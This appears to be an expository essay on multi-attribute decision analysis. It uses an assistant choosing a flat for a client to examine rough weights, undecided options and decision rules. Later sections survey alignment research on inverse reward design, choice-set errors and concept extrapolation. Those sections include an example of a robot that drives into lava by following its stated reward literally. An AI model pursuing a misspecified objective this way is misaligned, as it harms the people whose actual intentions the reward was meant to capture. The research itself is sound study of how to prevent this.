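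Equal weights have another advantage in prediction that they lack here. A statistician usually estimates weights from a limited sample, so the estimates partly reflect chance variation in that sample. Stillwell and Edwards cite Einhorn and Hogarth's 1975 argument that equal weights avoid this error because nobody has to estimate them. A person who knows that commute matters most to her isn't estimating it from a sample, so ignoring what she says loses information and saves only time.

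### When only undominated options remain

Wainer's condition of positive correlation is reasonable for a pool of applicants, where people with high test scores tend to have high grades. McClelland objects that it fails for the applicants who are hard to choose between, those with high scores and low grades or the reverse. A committee can easily decide on applicants who are strong on both measures or weak on both.

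Removing dominated options generally has this effect, because it takes away the options that are poor all round and leaves mostly options that are better in one respect and worse in another. With two attributes, ranking the undominated options by one always gives the reverse of ranking them by the other. With more attributes the effect is weaker, because small disadvantages on several attributes can offset an advantage on another.

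Stillwell and Edwards report an unpublished 1973 test by David Seaver. He used 1,000 options with five attributes, of which 100 options were undominated, and treated weights proportional to 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1 as the true ones. The table shows how well the totals under other weights correlated with the true totals.

| Weights used | All 1,000 options | The 100 undominated options |
|---|---|---|
| Right order, less steep (9, 7, 5, 3, 1) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
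| Equal | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Reversed order (1, 3, 5, 7, 9) | 0.34 | −0.16 |

The formula above gives 0.75 for equal weights and uncorrelated attributes, which matches the result for the full set. Among the undominated options, nine of the ten correlations between attributes were negative. Weights in the right order lost almost nothing, although they were far from the true weights.

Removing dominated options changes these correlations but not which option an agent picks. Equal weights never pick a dominated option, because the option that dominates it has a higher total, so the hit rate and the regret stay the same. The full set's correlation of 0.75 overstates how well equal weights rank the options worth considering, since much of it came from separating good options from ones nobody would choose.

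Rough weights can give totals that correlate highly with the true ones and still lead to a bad choice. Stillwell and Edwards constructed an example in which eight cars have random scores from 0 to 100 on four attributes, with true weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The car that ranks first under equal weights is worth 65.1 by the true weights, while the best car is worth 78.7, a loss of 17.3 percent. Yet the two sets of totals correlate at about 0.91 among all eight cars, and at 0.90 among the four that are not dominated. Equal weights rank the two good cars above the rest but put those two in the wrong order.

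The simulations provide little evidence about cases where people have to give up one good thing to get another, because they draw every score independently, which leaves the attributes uncorrelated. Danielson and Ekenberg saw no significant differences when they tried other distributions of scores, but changing the distribution on each attribute doesn't by itself create tradeoffs between attributes. A lack of dominated options doesn't create them either. In the simulations with nine attributes and nine options, at most one list in seven contains a dominated option, because one option rarely beats another on all nine attributes. Strong negative correlations between attributes arise when a few undominated options survive from a large set, or when market prices already reflect the tradeoffs. An agent that searches a very large set of plans will mostly face choices of this kind.

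### How much value is lost on the frontier

McClelland worked out the loss from choosing with the wrong weights when the options lie along a curve. Suppose two attributes trade off along a quarter circle, so that the squares of an option's two scores add up to 1. Someone whose true weights are 0.75 and 0.25 does best with scores of 0.95 and 0.32, for a weighted total of 0.79. Choosing with equal weights leads to scores of 0.71 on both attributes and a total of 0.71 by the true weights, which is 10 percent less. Choosing with the weights reversed leads to a total of 0.47, a loss of 40 percent.

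On this curve, the share of value kept equals the cosine of the angle between the true and assumed weights, drawn as arrows from zero. The same rule holds for three attributes on a sphere. With true weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, choosing with equal weights loses 15 percent of the best total, rank sum weights 1.5 percent and centroid weights about 0.1 percent.

The shape of the frontier matters as much as the weights. McClelland found that equal weights can lose up to 47 percent on a nearly straight frontier, where each gain on one attribute brings a roughly equal loss on the other. When the frontier bulges so far outward that some option is nearly perfect on both attributes, equal weights never lose more than about 8 percent. An agent can often see the frontier's shape from the options before it asks any questions about values.

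McClelland concluded that inaccurate weights lead to very small losses if their order is right. This is usually true on the sphere, but losses can be large when the client's true weights are extreme, because the order doesn't show how much the weights differ. If she cares only about commute, rank sum weights lose 20 percent. If she cares equally about all three attributes, centroid weights lose 15 percent.

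Stillwell and Edwards also looked at three real evaluations in which people had given ratio weights. The table shows how closely totals under simpler weights correlated with totals under the ratio weights.

| Evaluation | Options | Attributes | Equal weights | Rank sum weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School desegregation plans for Los Angeles | 7 | 144 | 0.92 at most | 0.98 or more |
| Hypothetical nuclear waste sites | 6 | 7 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
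| Cars from 1978 | 31 | 11 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

In Los Angeles, every method, including equal weights, picked the same plan as the school board members' ratio weights, so choosing that plan did not require the more than 150 ratio judgments the analysts had collected. But equal weights ranked the full set of plans much less accurately. No formula based on rank order was reliably the best. Rank reciprocal weights did best for the cars, with a correlation of 0.93, but they ranked the waste sites less accurately than equal weights did.

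These comparisons assume the ratio weights are true, which is generous. The waste-site weights were averages over ten nuclear specialists. When each specialist gave weights twice, the two sets correlated at 0.93 on average, but the weights of two different specialists correlated at only 0.39. For a group like that, whose weights are used is likely to matter more than which formula is used.

McClelland gives two cases where the value lost is known. J. R. Newman compared 24 cars on 11 attributes, using the Automobile Club of Southern California's own weights. Equal weights picked a car worth 59 points, 13 percent less than the best car's 68. Weights based on the attributes' order of importance picked the best car.

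The other case is a choice of handgun ammunition for the Denver police. Experts scored 80 bullets on how well they stopped a person and on how unlikely they were to cause death. Only three could be the best choice, whatever the weights. If the true weight on stopping power were 0.7, equal weights would pick a bullet with 65 percent of the best available value. Weights of two thirds and one third, with the larger on the criterion that matters more, would always pick one with at least 88 percent.

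## How new options leave an old specification undecided

The tests so far compared options on a fixed list. The client's order of weights (commute, then rent, then space) was enough to prove that P was the best of three flats, but more flats can come onto the market after she states that order. The old order can fail in four ways when a new flat appears. In some cases the assistant's usual tests show that the choice is undecided again, but in others they give a clear but wrong answer.

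### A flat that the order cannot compare with P

Flat N scores 0.6 on commute, 0.9 on rent and 0.6 on space. The table gives the total scores of N and P at the three corners of the feasible weights.

| Flat | (1, 0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.567 |
| N | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.700 |

A specification doesn't decide between two options when some feasible weights favor one and others favor the other. Here P scores higher under 59 percent of the feasible weights and N under the rest, so two clients who gave the assistant the same ranking can need different options. A client with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 should take N, which scores 0.69 to P's 0.66, while a client with weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 should take P, which scores 0.81 to N's 0.65.

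The specification leaves P and N undecided because of the direction of the difference between them. P's scores minus N's are 0.3, −0.4 and −0.3, so the running totals of the difference, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.4, change sign. The running totals did not change sign when the assistant compared P with Q and with R. The size of the difference does not affect this test. A flat with scores a tenth of the way from P's to N's would also be undecided against P, although the client could lose at most 0.03 by choosing wrongly between those two.

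The assistant can detect this failure without any new information, because the corner test, which once proved P best, now gives a mixed result. It can also calculate that choosing P loses at most 0.133 and choosing N at most 0.30. If the client added that commute counts at least two and a third times as much as rent, P would be the best flat again. P still dominates Q and R. However, Salo and Hämäläinen show that some rules for choosing between undecided options can reverse the order of two existing options when a third is added.

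### A flat outside the old range

Suppose the client's weights are 0.4 for commute, 0.35 for rent and 0.25 for a third attribute, on a scale where a rent of 1,500 pounds a month scores 0 and 1,000 pounds scores 1. Then a subsidized flat, L, appears at 500 pounds, and the assistant resets the scale so that 500 pounds scores 1. The range of rents has doubled, so the weight on rent must double relative to the others. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights become 0.30, 0.52 and 0.19. "Commute matters more than rent" no longer holds, because it compared commute with a 500-pound difference in rent and the difference is now 1,000 pounds.

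An assistant that redraws the scale but keeps the order of the weights can wrongly conclude that one option dominates another. Suppose L scores 0.1 on commute, 1 on rent and 0.3 on space. P's rent score falls from 0.5 to 0.25 on the new scale, so its running totals are 0.9, 1.15 and 1.45, against 0.1, 1.1 and 1.4 for L. P seems to dominate because its totals are all higher. But if every pound of rent counts equally, the client's adjusted weights give L 0.60 and P 0.45.

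The assistant avoids the error if it keeps the scale unchanged and gives L a rent score of 2. The corner test then correctly finds P and L undecided. Monat describes a 2008 method that fixes each scale at a "neutral" and a "good" level, so that real options can score below 0 or above 100. The assistant still has to guess how the scale continues below 1,000 pounds, because the client has never said what a fall in rent from 1,000 to 500 pounds is worth to her. It may be worth less than the fall from 1,500 to 1,000.

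The assistant can easily detect the change if it has recorded the ranges, because 500 pounds lies outside them. If it recorded only the order, it can't tell from its specification that anything has changed.

The agent also can't count on the client to notice, since people adjust their weights too little in the experiments that Monat collects. In one of these, von Nitzsch and Weber's 1993 study *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, this bias was smaller when the researchers inferred the weights by regression than when they asked for ratios directly. Fischer's 1995 study, *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, favored swing weights and explicit tradeoffs over direct ratings. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight in the analytic hierarchy process* found that these two methods also do better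 than a popular method that builds weights from pairwise comparisons.

One explanation is that people already have a range in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) concluded from two experiments that people judge importance over ranges they find plausible and don't change their weights because of minor changes in the set of alternatives. If the client had been thinking of rents between 500 and 2,000 pounds all along, L would change nothing, and her order would hold on that wider scale. Consistent with this, Monat reports that in five of six experiments by Beattie and Baron, participants didn't adjust their weights to the range. The exception used invented scales that participants couldn't relate to anything they knew.

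However, von Nitzsch and Weber tested weights based on such an intuitive range and found them no better than the others. Monat also cites a study by Goldstein in which graduate students judging apartments did change their weights when the range of rents changed. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that she uses a fixed private range or that she adjusts her weights properly when the range changes. It can ask whether she would rather save 500 pounds a month or cut her commute from one stated length to another, and store her answer with those amounts.

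### A flat that differs where the old ones tied

Flat M scores 0.95 on commute, 0.6 on rent and 0.4 on space, so it beats P on all three, but it is damp. P, Q and R are all dry, so the weight on dryness canceled out of every comparison between them and the assistant had no reason to ask about it. The choice between M and P now depends on that weight. If dryness scores 1 and damp scores 0, and the client divides the rest of her weight 0.5 to 0.3 to 0.2 among the other three criteria, P is the better flat whenever dryness has a weight above 0.07.

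The assistant can detect the problem only if dryness is on its list of attributes. If dryness is listed and its weight is left open, the feasible weights have a fourth corner that puts all the weight on dryness. P wins there and M wins at the other three, so the test correctly shows that the choice between them is undecided.

If dryness is missing from the list, M dominates P under every set of weights, even without the client's order. No further statement about commute, rent or space could change that. The assistant would have to notice something outside its specification, such as a word in the surveyor's report that no earlier report contained. It might also be suspicious that M is closer, cheaper and larger than P, because where rents reflect quality, such a flat probably has a defect that the three scores don't measure.

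### A flat for which the weighted sum is wrong

Flat H has a room the client could work in, which none of the old flats has. It scores 0.1 on commute, 0.5 on rent and 1 on space. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its total is 0.40, far below P's 0.66, and P even dominates H under the client's order. But in H she would work at home four days out of five, so she would make the long journey only a fifth as often. The commute then takes 0.09 off H's total instead of 0.45, which raises it to 0.76 and makes H the better flat.

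Her preferences violate preferential independence, since she would pay less extra rent for a short commute if the flat had a study. The violation didn't affect the old choice because none of those flats had a study. The assistant could use a weighted sum again if it redefined the commute attribute as hours spent commuting each week, but it would first have to realize that the change was needed.

Curvature causes the same failure more gradually. Suppose true value is the product of two scores, x and y, and the assistant fits a weighted sum around one option. If another option differs from it by Δx and Δy, the weighted sum is wrong by Δx times Δy. The error is 0.01 when both scores differ by 0.1, and 0.25 when both differ by 0.5. In a related argument for scales that span only the options at hand, Monat mentions that a smaller range makes a false assumption of preferential independence less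 likely. A weighted sum that works well for similar flats becomes less reliable as the flats become more varied.

The assistant cannot detect this failure from its specification, because the client never said that her values form a weighted sum. The assistant assumed this to interpret what she did say. Asking her to choose between P and H could reveal the problem. If she picks H, no weights that follow her order fit her answer, and the feasible set becomes empty. The assistant can then tell that something is wrong, but not whether the weighted sum is wrong, the order is wrong or she answered carelessly.

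### How undecided pairs multiply

An option is Pareto-optimal when no other available option is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. An agent that knows nothing about the weights cannot rank any two Pareto-optimal options that differ, so the number of such options measures how much the agent still has to decide.

Bai, Devroye and colleagues (2005), in *Maxima in Hypercubes*, collect about a dozen formulas for the expected number when all scores are random and independent. One of them has a simple explanation. Take n options with d attributes and look at the option that is worst on the first attribute. It can't dominate any other option, so removing it doesn't affect which of the others are Pareto-optimal. It is Pareto-optimal itself only if no other option dominates it on the remaining d − 1 attributes. If μ(n, d) is the expected number, then

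μ(n, d) = μ(n − 1, d) + μ(n, d − 1)/n

With one attribute, only one option is best, so μ(n, 1) = 1. With two attributes, the formula gives Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. With three, it gives (Hₙ² + Hₙ⁽²⁾)/2, where Hₙ⁽²⁾ is the sum of 1/k² for k from 1 to n. Applying the formula repeatedly gives the values for more attributes.

| Options | 3 attributes | 5 attributes | 10 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
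| 100 | 14 | 44 | 94 |
| 10,000 | 49 | 426 | 4,947 |

With three attributes, the number of undecided options grows much more slowly than the list. The hundredth flat to arrive has a 14 percent chance of being Pareto-optimal, and the ten-thousandth has a 0.5 percent chance, so the assistant can dismiss most new flats at once. But the number of pairs it can't rank still grows, from 10 among five Pareto-optimal flats to 1,176 among 49.

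Adding attributes makes it far harder to rule options out than adding more options does. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) shows that dominated options, those worse than some other option on every attribute, disappear once the number of attributes passes about 2.885 times the natural logarithm of the number of options. A rough count gives the same threshold. One random option beats another on all d attributes with probability 1/2ᵈ, and n options form n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the expected number of pairs in which the first option dominates the second falls below one when d exceeds about 2 log₂ n. For 10,000 options, the threshold is about 27 attributes, beyond which an agent without weights can usually rule out nothing.

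Assuming independent scores makes a flat-hunter's choice look easier than it is, because real flats involve trade-offs. Bai and colleagues also give a result for options whose scores can't add up to more than 1. With three attributes, about 1,200 of 10,000 options are then Pareto-optimal, compared with 49 when scores are independent.

Knowing the order of the client's weights settles many of these cases but leaves many others undecided. If a new flat's three scores are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the order shows that P is better 60 percent of the time and that the new flat is better 5 percent of the time, leaving 35 percent undecided. After five such flats, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one can't be ranked against P.

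### Rewards written for one setting

AI designers have the same problem when they write a reward function, which gives a number to each state a robot can reach. The robot picks the route with the highest total. Since its options are whole routes, a change in its surroundings gives it new routes to choose from. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward function it is given as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret that evidence based on the setting she had in mind.

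In one example, Alice expects her robot to cross grass and dirt. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, and she doesn't think of lava. If the robot meets lava and follows her reward literally, it drives straight in.

The method assumes that Alice tends to write rewards that lead to good behavior in the training setting. The true reward of a route is w·φ, where φ counts features such as cells of grass and w holds the true weights. If φ̃ is the average count when the robot follows Alice's stated reward in training, the probability of each possible w is

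P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's belief before it sees the reward, and β measures how good a designer it thinks Alice is. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward she could have written. No training route crosses lava, so the weight on lava always multiplies a count of zero and drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the robot's prior beliefs treat the weights independently, seeing Alice's reward leaves it exactly as uncertain about the lava weight as before. The weight on dryness cancelled out in the same way while all the flats were dry.

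Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then have the robot sample weights from this distribution and choose a route that does well even under the least favorable sample. In their grid experiments, the training maps had no lava and the test maps were 5 percent lava. Their robot avoided lava that a robot following the stated reward drove through.

In another test, two sensors gave matching readings for every type of terrain in training but not for lava, which registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. Alice's reward didn't indicate which sensor to trust, just as the Shanghai drivers' routes didn't show whether they wanted to save fuel or time. The robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

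These tests gave the robot a feature for lava. A harder version replaced that feature with 50 raw measurements of each cell. The robot still avoided lava when Alice's reward was a weighted sum of those measurements. It did much worse when a classifier first labeled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the labels discard most of what makes lava look unusual. This gives some hope that an agent can handle attributes missing from its specification, provided it keeps detailed data. An assistant has some chance of noticing damp only if it keeps the surveyor's full report, not just three scores.

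Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, including "a giant pot of gold." The method also works only if the true reward is among those the robot considers. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum of them would represent what Alice wants, and the robot would face the same problem as in the example of the flat with a study.

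Two follow-ups loosen these limits. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) allows the true reward to be something other than a weighted sum, as long as the robot can compute approximate probabilities over the candidate rewards. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines them as separate pieces of evidence about the true reward. A weight that has no effect in one environment may affect behavior in another, so the combined evidence can rule out more candidates.

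### Mistakes about what the person could have chosen

Inverse reward design works only if the robot knows which setting the designer had in mind. Learning from someone's choices similarly requires knowing which options they turned down, because a choice is informative only in comparison with those options. Suppose the client rented R last year, when her only alternative was a basement that was worse in every way. If the assistant believes she also turned down P and Q, it will conclude that she values space over commute, when the reverse is true.

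*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

They sorted such mistakes into five classes and tested each in 24 simulated cases on small grids with lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route she could think of, and the robot inferred her reward while mistaken about which routes she had considered. Regret here is how much less value the robot achieved than it would have if it had known which routes she had really considered, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

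| Robot's assumed set, compared with the person's | Sets that contain the best route | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Both | 0.04 |
| Larger | Both | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Both | −0.001 |
| Larger | Only the robot's | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | Only the robot's | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes didn't change the robot's behavior enough to matter. The average in the last row comes from a few disasters, with regret as high as 24.7. These can happen when the person's choice is the best she had but the worst in the set the robot imagines. The robot then concludes that she wants the opposite of what she wants. In one case it inferred that she wanted to take the longest possible route and touch as much lava as possible.

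Freedman and colleagues suggest that, when unsure, robots should assume that a person chose from a large set of options. If the robot's set includes everything the person considered, and she considered at least two routes of different value, then the set contains something worse than her choice, which limits the robot's error. This advice fails in the peanut example because the shopper noticed only one pack, and the robot's larger set makes her purchase look like the worst one available. The grids are also very simple, and in the main experiments the researchers drew the sets at random instead of modeling what real people overlook.

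If the person chooses something the robot thought impossible, the robot can tell on its own that it was wrong about her options, and Freedman and colleagues say it should then fall back on a safe default. Two sources of evidence together can reveal other mistakes. If the client has already told the assistant that commute comes first, no weights fit both her statement and the assistant's false conclusion from R, so the assistant has reason to ask what else she saw last year.

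### When the attributes themselves break down

In the failures so far, the old attributes keep their meaning. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) is about cases where that meaning changes. The paper calls it "model splintering" when features or concepts shift as the world changes. Coauthor Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in an overview of his posts on concept extrapolation that this is a problem for almost all methods of alignment.

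The client's "commute" can also split in two. Suppose the old flats are all on one railway line, where shorter journeys are also cheaper. Then a flat appears beside a fast, expensive ferry. Commute is now two attributes, time and fare, and the old weight of 0.5 covers both. Say the ferry flat matches P on time, scores 0.1 on fare against P's 0.9, and leads by 0.1 on both rent and space. P is better if fare gets more than about 0.06 of that 0.5. Nothing the client has said determines how to divide the weight, because no old choice depended on the division. Franklin and colleagues argue that an aligned AI must be able to extend such concepts safely to new contexts.

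An agent could instead ask the person whenever a case is unclear. In *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, Armstrong attributes this proposal to Rohin Shah, a coauthor of the choice-set study. Armstrong's main objection is that an AI needs to know a good deal about human values to tell when to ask. "Shall I move six cm to the right?" is normally a pointless question, but it is vital when a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. A robot with no attribute for the cat, like the assistant with no attribute for damp, doesn't ask because its comparison looks settled.

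One commenter objects that this demands too much. A person can help someone else, or even an alien, without knowing everything the other would want on reflection. The helper would make mistakes, but probably not catastrophic ones. Armstrong answers that the helper would first need to understand how the alien thinks. The commenter agrees but sees no reason why the helper couldn't learn that while acting cautiously.

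The damp flat example supports the commenter on one point. The assistant needed dryness on its list to see that the list didn't decide between P and M, but it didn't need to know how much weight dryness had. Similarly, a robot that knows only that harm to animals might matter knows enough to stop and ask. Armstrong himself accepts that an AI can be aligned without knowing all human values, provided it has enough to work out the rest as needed.

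A long list of attributes with loose weights would therefore catch many failures that a short list misses. But the agent may also have to ask many more questions. If the options differ on every attribute, 27 independent attributes are enough to leave almost every pair among 10,000 options undecided. An attribute on which two options tie, however, doesn't affect the comparison between them. When there is no cat, moving six centimeters to the right ties with staying put on nearly everything the robot could have on its list.

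## Rules for choosing when the specification does not decide

The client's ranking of commute, rent and space doesn't settle the choice between flats P and N. The assistant could ask her for more detail, but if it can't reach her before someone else takes the flats, it has to choose with what it knows. Decision analysts call a method for making such a choice a decision rule, and the standard rules lead to different choices between P and N.

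### What each rule picks

Maximin picks the option whose lowest total over the feasible weights is highest. Maximax picks the option with the highest maximum total, and the central value rule picks the one with the highest midpoint between its lowest and highest totals. Minimax regret picks the option that minimizes the most the client could lose by taking it instead of another option on the list. The assistant can calculate all these figures from the corners of the set of feasible weights.

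Other rules use a single set of weights, such as equal weights or the rank order centroid, which averages the corners of the feasible set. One can also measure the share of feasible weights under which each option is best.

| Rule | Figure for P | Figure for N | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0.567 | 0.600 | N |
| Maximax | 0.900 | 0.750 | P |
| Central value | 0.733 | 0.675 | P |
| Minimax regret | 0.133 | 0.300 | P |
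| Equal weights | 0.567 | 0.700 | N |
| Rank order centroid | 0.722 | 0.683 | P |
| Share of feasible weights | 59% | 41% | P |

Maximin selects N because its lowest total, 0.600, is higher than P's, 0.567, but these totals occur under different weights. P's total is lowest when all three attributes count equally, and N's is lowest when only commute counts, in which case P is worth 0.90. Minimax regret always compares the flats under the same weights.

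Maximin also depends on where a scale starts. Suppose P is 15 minutes from work, N is 30, and the commute scale runs from 60 minutes to 10. On a scale from 55 minutes to 5, both flats would score 0.1 less on commute. The scale is the same length, so the weights don't change if every minute counts equally. But P's lowest total is now 0.533 and N's is 0.500, so maximin picks P. The regrets stay the same, because the shift lowers both flats' totals by the same amount.

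If the assistant can say how likely each set of weights is, it can pick the option with the highest expected total. When all the feasible weights are equally likely, this is the option with the highest total at the centroid. P's expected regret is then 0.02, far below its worst case, and N's is 0.06. But N is better by about 0.02 if the client's weights are more like those of the simulated people who rated each attribute separately, whose weights averaged 0.52, 0.32 and 0.15. Salo and Hämäläinen warn that obtaining a full probability distribution from a person would take a great deal of work.

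The share of feasible weights under which an option is best doesn't measure how much better that option is. The original method based on this share, called SMAA, also recommends only options that are best under some weights, so it would never pick a compromise like flat S. Salo and Hämäläinen call this a rather optimistic attitude to missing information. Later versions also take into account how high an option ranks when it isn't the best, and can recommend such a compromise.

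### How the rules compare in simulations

Sarabando and Dias (2009), in *Multiattribute Choice With Ordinal Information*, tested several of these rules for an agent that knows only the order of the weights. They simulated decisions with 5 to 15 attributes and 5 to 50 options, running 5,000 simulations for each combination. Using centroid weights led to the best option 81 percent of the time on average, compared with 67 percent for maximin, 64 percent for minimax regret and 63 percent for the central value rule. Equal weights and maximax did worse.

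The test favored centroid weights because it drew the true weights evenly from all the weights that fit the order. The other rules also use less of the information in the order. With fifteen attributes, the set of weights that fit the order has fifteen corners. The centroid averages all of them, while maximin judges each option at one corner and the central value rule at two. This may be why those rules did worse as the number of attributes grew, while centroid weights did slightly better.

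Salo and Hämäläinen's own simulations instead found that rules based on central values tended to lose the least value. The simulations gave the rules an interval for the ratio between two weights, made by dividing and multiplying the true ratio by the same number. If the true ratio is 3 and the number is 2, the interval runs from 1.5 to 6. Anyone who knows the method can recover the true ratio, since the square root of 1.5 times 6 is 3. Real people's intervals are unlikely to be centered on the true ratio in this way, and Salo and Hämäläinen point out that this symmetry may explain why rules that aim for the middle did so well.

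Centroid weights don't show how much the client could lose if the weights are wrong. To limit that loss, Sarabando and Dias suggest first looking for options whose worst regret is at most 0.10. Such options existed in 17 to 44 percent of their simulated decisions, depending on the size of the problem, and they included the best option more than 90 percent of the time. P narrowly fails this test, with a worst regret of 0.133.

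If no option passes, they suggest dropping any option that could lose to a rival by more than 0.10 but could never beat that rival by more than 0.10. P and N both survive because each could win by more than 0.10. With a tolerance of 0.20, the assistant would drop N. This method occasionally eliminates every option, because three options can eliminate one another in a cycle. A simpler method is to keep the top two options under centroid weights, which retained the best option about 90 percent of the time.

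Salo and Hämäläinen still find no conclusive guidance on which rule to use in a later version of their review. Their earlier version suggests central values for frequent decisions with modest stakes, and cautious rules such as maximin when the stakes are high and much is uncertain. They also warn that group members may argue for whichever rule picks their favorite option, so the group should agree on a rule beforehand or look at the results of several. An AI agent that chose its rule after seeing the results could justify either flat, so its designers have good reason to fix the rule in advance.

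### When an unchosen option changes the ranking

Salo and Hämäläinen give an example with two attributes and no information about the weights. Minimax regret ranks option A above option B, but ranks B above A once option C is added.

| Option | Scores | Worst regret without C | Worst regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.8, 0.1 | | 0.5 |

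C is far better than A on the first attribute, which doubles the most the client could lose by choosing A. The most the client could lose by choosing B is still 0.3, A's advantage over B on the second attribute. Adding C therefore switches the rule's choice from A to B, even though neither has changed and the rule doesn't choose C. Analysts call this a rank reversal.

When options are ranked by the share of feasible weights under which each is best, adding a third option can reverse the order of the first two, just as a third candidate can change who wins an election. Suppose one option scores 0.7 on the first criterion and 0 on the second, and another scores 0 and 0.6. The first is best under 54 percent of the weights and the second under 46 percent. Adding a third option that scores 0.6 and 0.225 cuts the first option's share to 31 percent and the second's to 38 percent, which is now the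 largest share.

Adding an option cannot change how a rule ranks the existing ones if the rule gives each option a number that depends on that option alone. Maximin, maximax, central values and any fixed set of weights all meet this condition. Rankings can still change if the analyst rescales the scores to fit the options on the list without adjusting the weights, because a new option can then change every other option's score.

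Whether a reversal is an error depends on what the ranking is for. If the client has fixed values, C can't change which of A and B is better for her, so at least one of the two rankings must be wrong as a statement about value. Both are correct as statements about what she stands to lose, because she could lose more by choosing A once C is available. Someone who controls the list can exploit this, as when a letting agent who wants to rent out B adds C, knowing that nobody will take it.

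Salo and Hämäläinen advise people who can't accept reversals to choose by another rule, and to use the worst regret only to judge whether more questions are worth asking. But immunity to reversals isn't enough to recommend a rule. Maximin is immune, yet its choice changed when the start of the commute scale moved by five minutes. Centroid weights avoid both problems as long as the weights match the ranges.

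### Unknown preferences and missing ones

The rules so far assume the client has true weights that the assistant doesn't know. But she may have no settled weights, in which case nothing about her makes either P or N better than the other.

Economists usually rule this out by assuming completeness, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) mentions the common defense that people do choose in the end, but lists several theorists who deny that rationality requires completeness. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) discusses reasons to think that real people's preferences are incomplete. Choices alone don't show whether preferences are complete, because a client who signs for N may have preferred it, been indifferent, or had no preference and needed somewhere to live.

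Ruth Chang argues in *The possibility of parity* (2002) that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such options "on a par." Suppose someone is choosing between careers in accounting and skydiving, and neither seems better. If they were equally good, a small raise for accountants would make accounting better, so if the raise doesn't settle the choice, the careers weren't equally good.

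This test rules out equality but not ignorance, because unknown weights produce the same pattern. If P's commute score rose by 0.01, P would be best under 62 percent of the feasible weights instead of 59, and the choice would still be undecided. Chang therefore uses an example from taste, where ignorance is implausible. Someone comparing a cup of coffee with a cup of tea is the authority on which tastes better to her now. She may find that neither tastes better, and that this remains true when the tea is slightly improved.

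The example is convincing for drinks, but a person choosing a career or a flat knows much less about her options. Other philosophers explain hard choices differently. Joseph Raz held that the options are incomparable, and John Broome has argued that "better" is vague in such cases.

In an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), Chang accepts that one length must be greater than, less than or equal to another, but denies that values work this way. According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, she holds that most AI systems are built on the assumption that they do, which makes those systems ill-suited to decisions such as choosing between two job candidates with different qualifications.

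The assistant can use the corner test to reject Q whether the client's weights are unknown or unsettled, because P beats Q under every weighting that fits what she has said. How to choose between P and N depends on which it is. If her weights are unknown, the assistant can represent its uncertainty as a probability distribution over them, and more information can reduce that uncertainty. If her weights are unsettled, there are no true weights for the probabilities to describe, and P's worst regret of 0.133 is a loss by a standard she doesn't hold. Either flat is then acceptable, and the assistant needs a decision from her more than information. Chang believes a person can make one option better for herself by committing to it, which a machine can't do on her behalf.

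Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents built to optimize several objectives at once can't recognize when options are incommensurable, and that having a human step in is not enough in many settings.

### Objectives that leave some comparisons open

Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not rank every possible outcome. His evidence comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people at different levels of welfare. Philosophers have found sets of plausible principles that no complete ranking can satisfy. In such a set, one principle requires outcome B to be at least as good as A, another requires C to be at least as good as B, and the last requires A to be better than C.

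One solution is a partial ranking that leaves some pairs undecided. Eckersley proves that such a ranking must leave at least two steps of the circle open, because if only one were open, the others would together settle it. Another is to assign a probability that one outcome is better than another. Every complete ranking breaks at least one step, so the probabilities of breaking the steps must add up to at least 1. In a circle of four steps, at least one principle must therefore have at least a 25 percent chance of being broken.

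When a partial ranking doesn't decide between options, an agent could do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or treat the undecided options as equally good. Eckersley finds none of these ideal. Probabilities allow more flexible rules, such as taking the option most likely to be best if it leads by a set margin, and otherwise asking. If all the client's feasible weights are equally likely, P has a 59 percent chance of being best and N has 41 percent. With a required margin of 20 points, this 18-point lead is too small, so the agent would ask her to choose.

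The impossibility results don't prove that there is no correct ranking, since one of the principles could be false. Eckersley argues that, without agreement on which principle to give up, it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a powerful system. This is a good argument for leaving contested moral questions open, but it is weaker for choosing a flat, where the client's preferences don't form a cycle.

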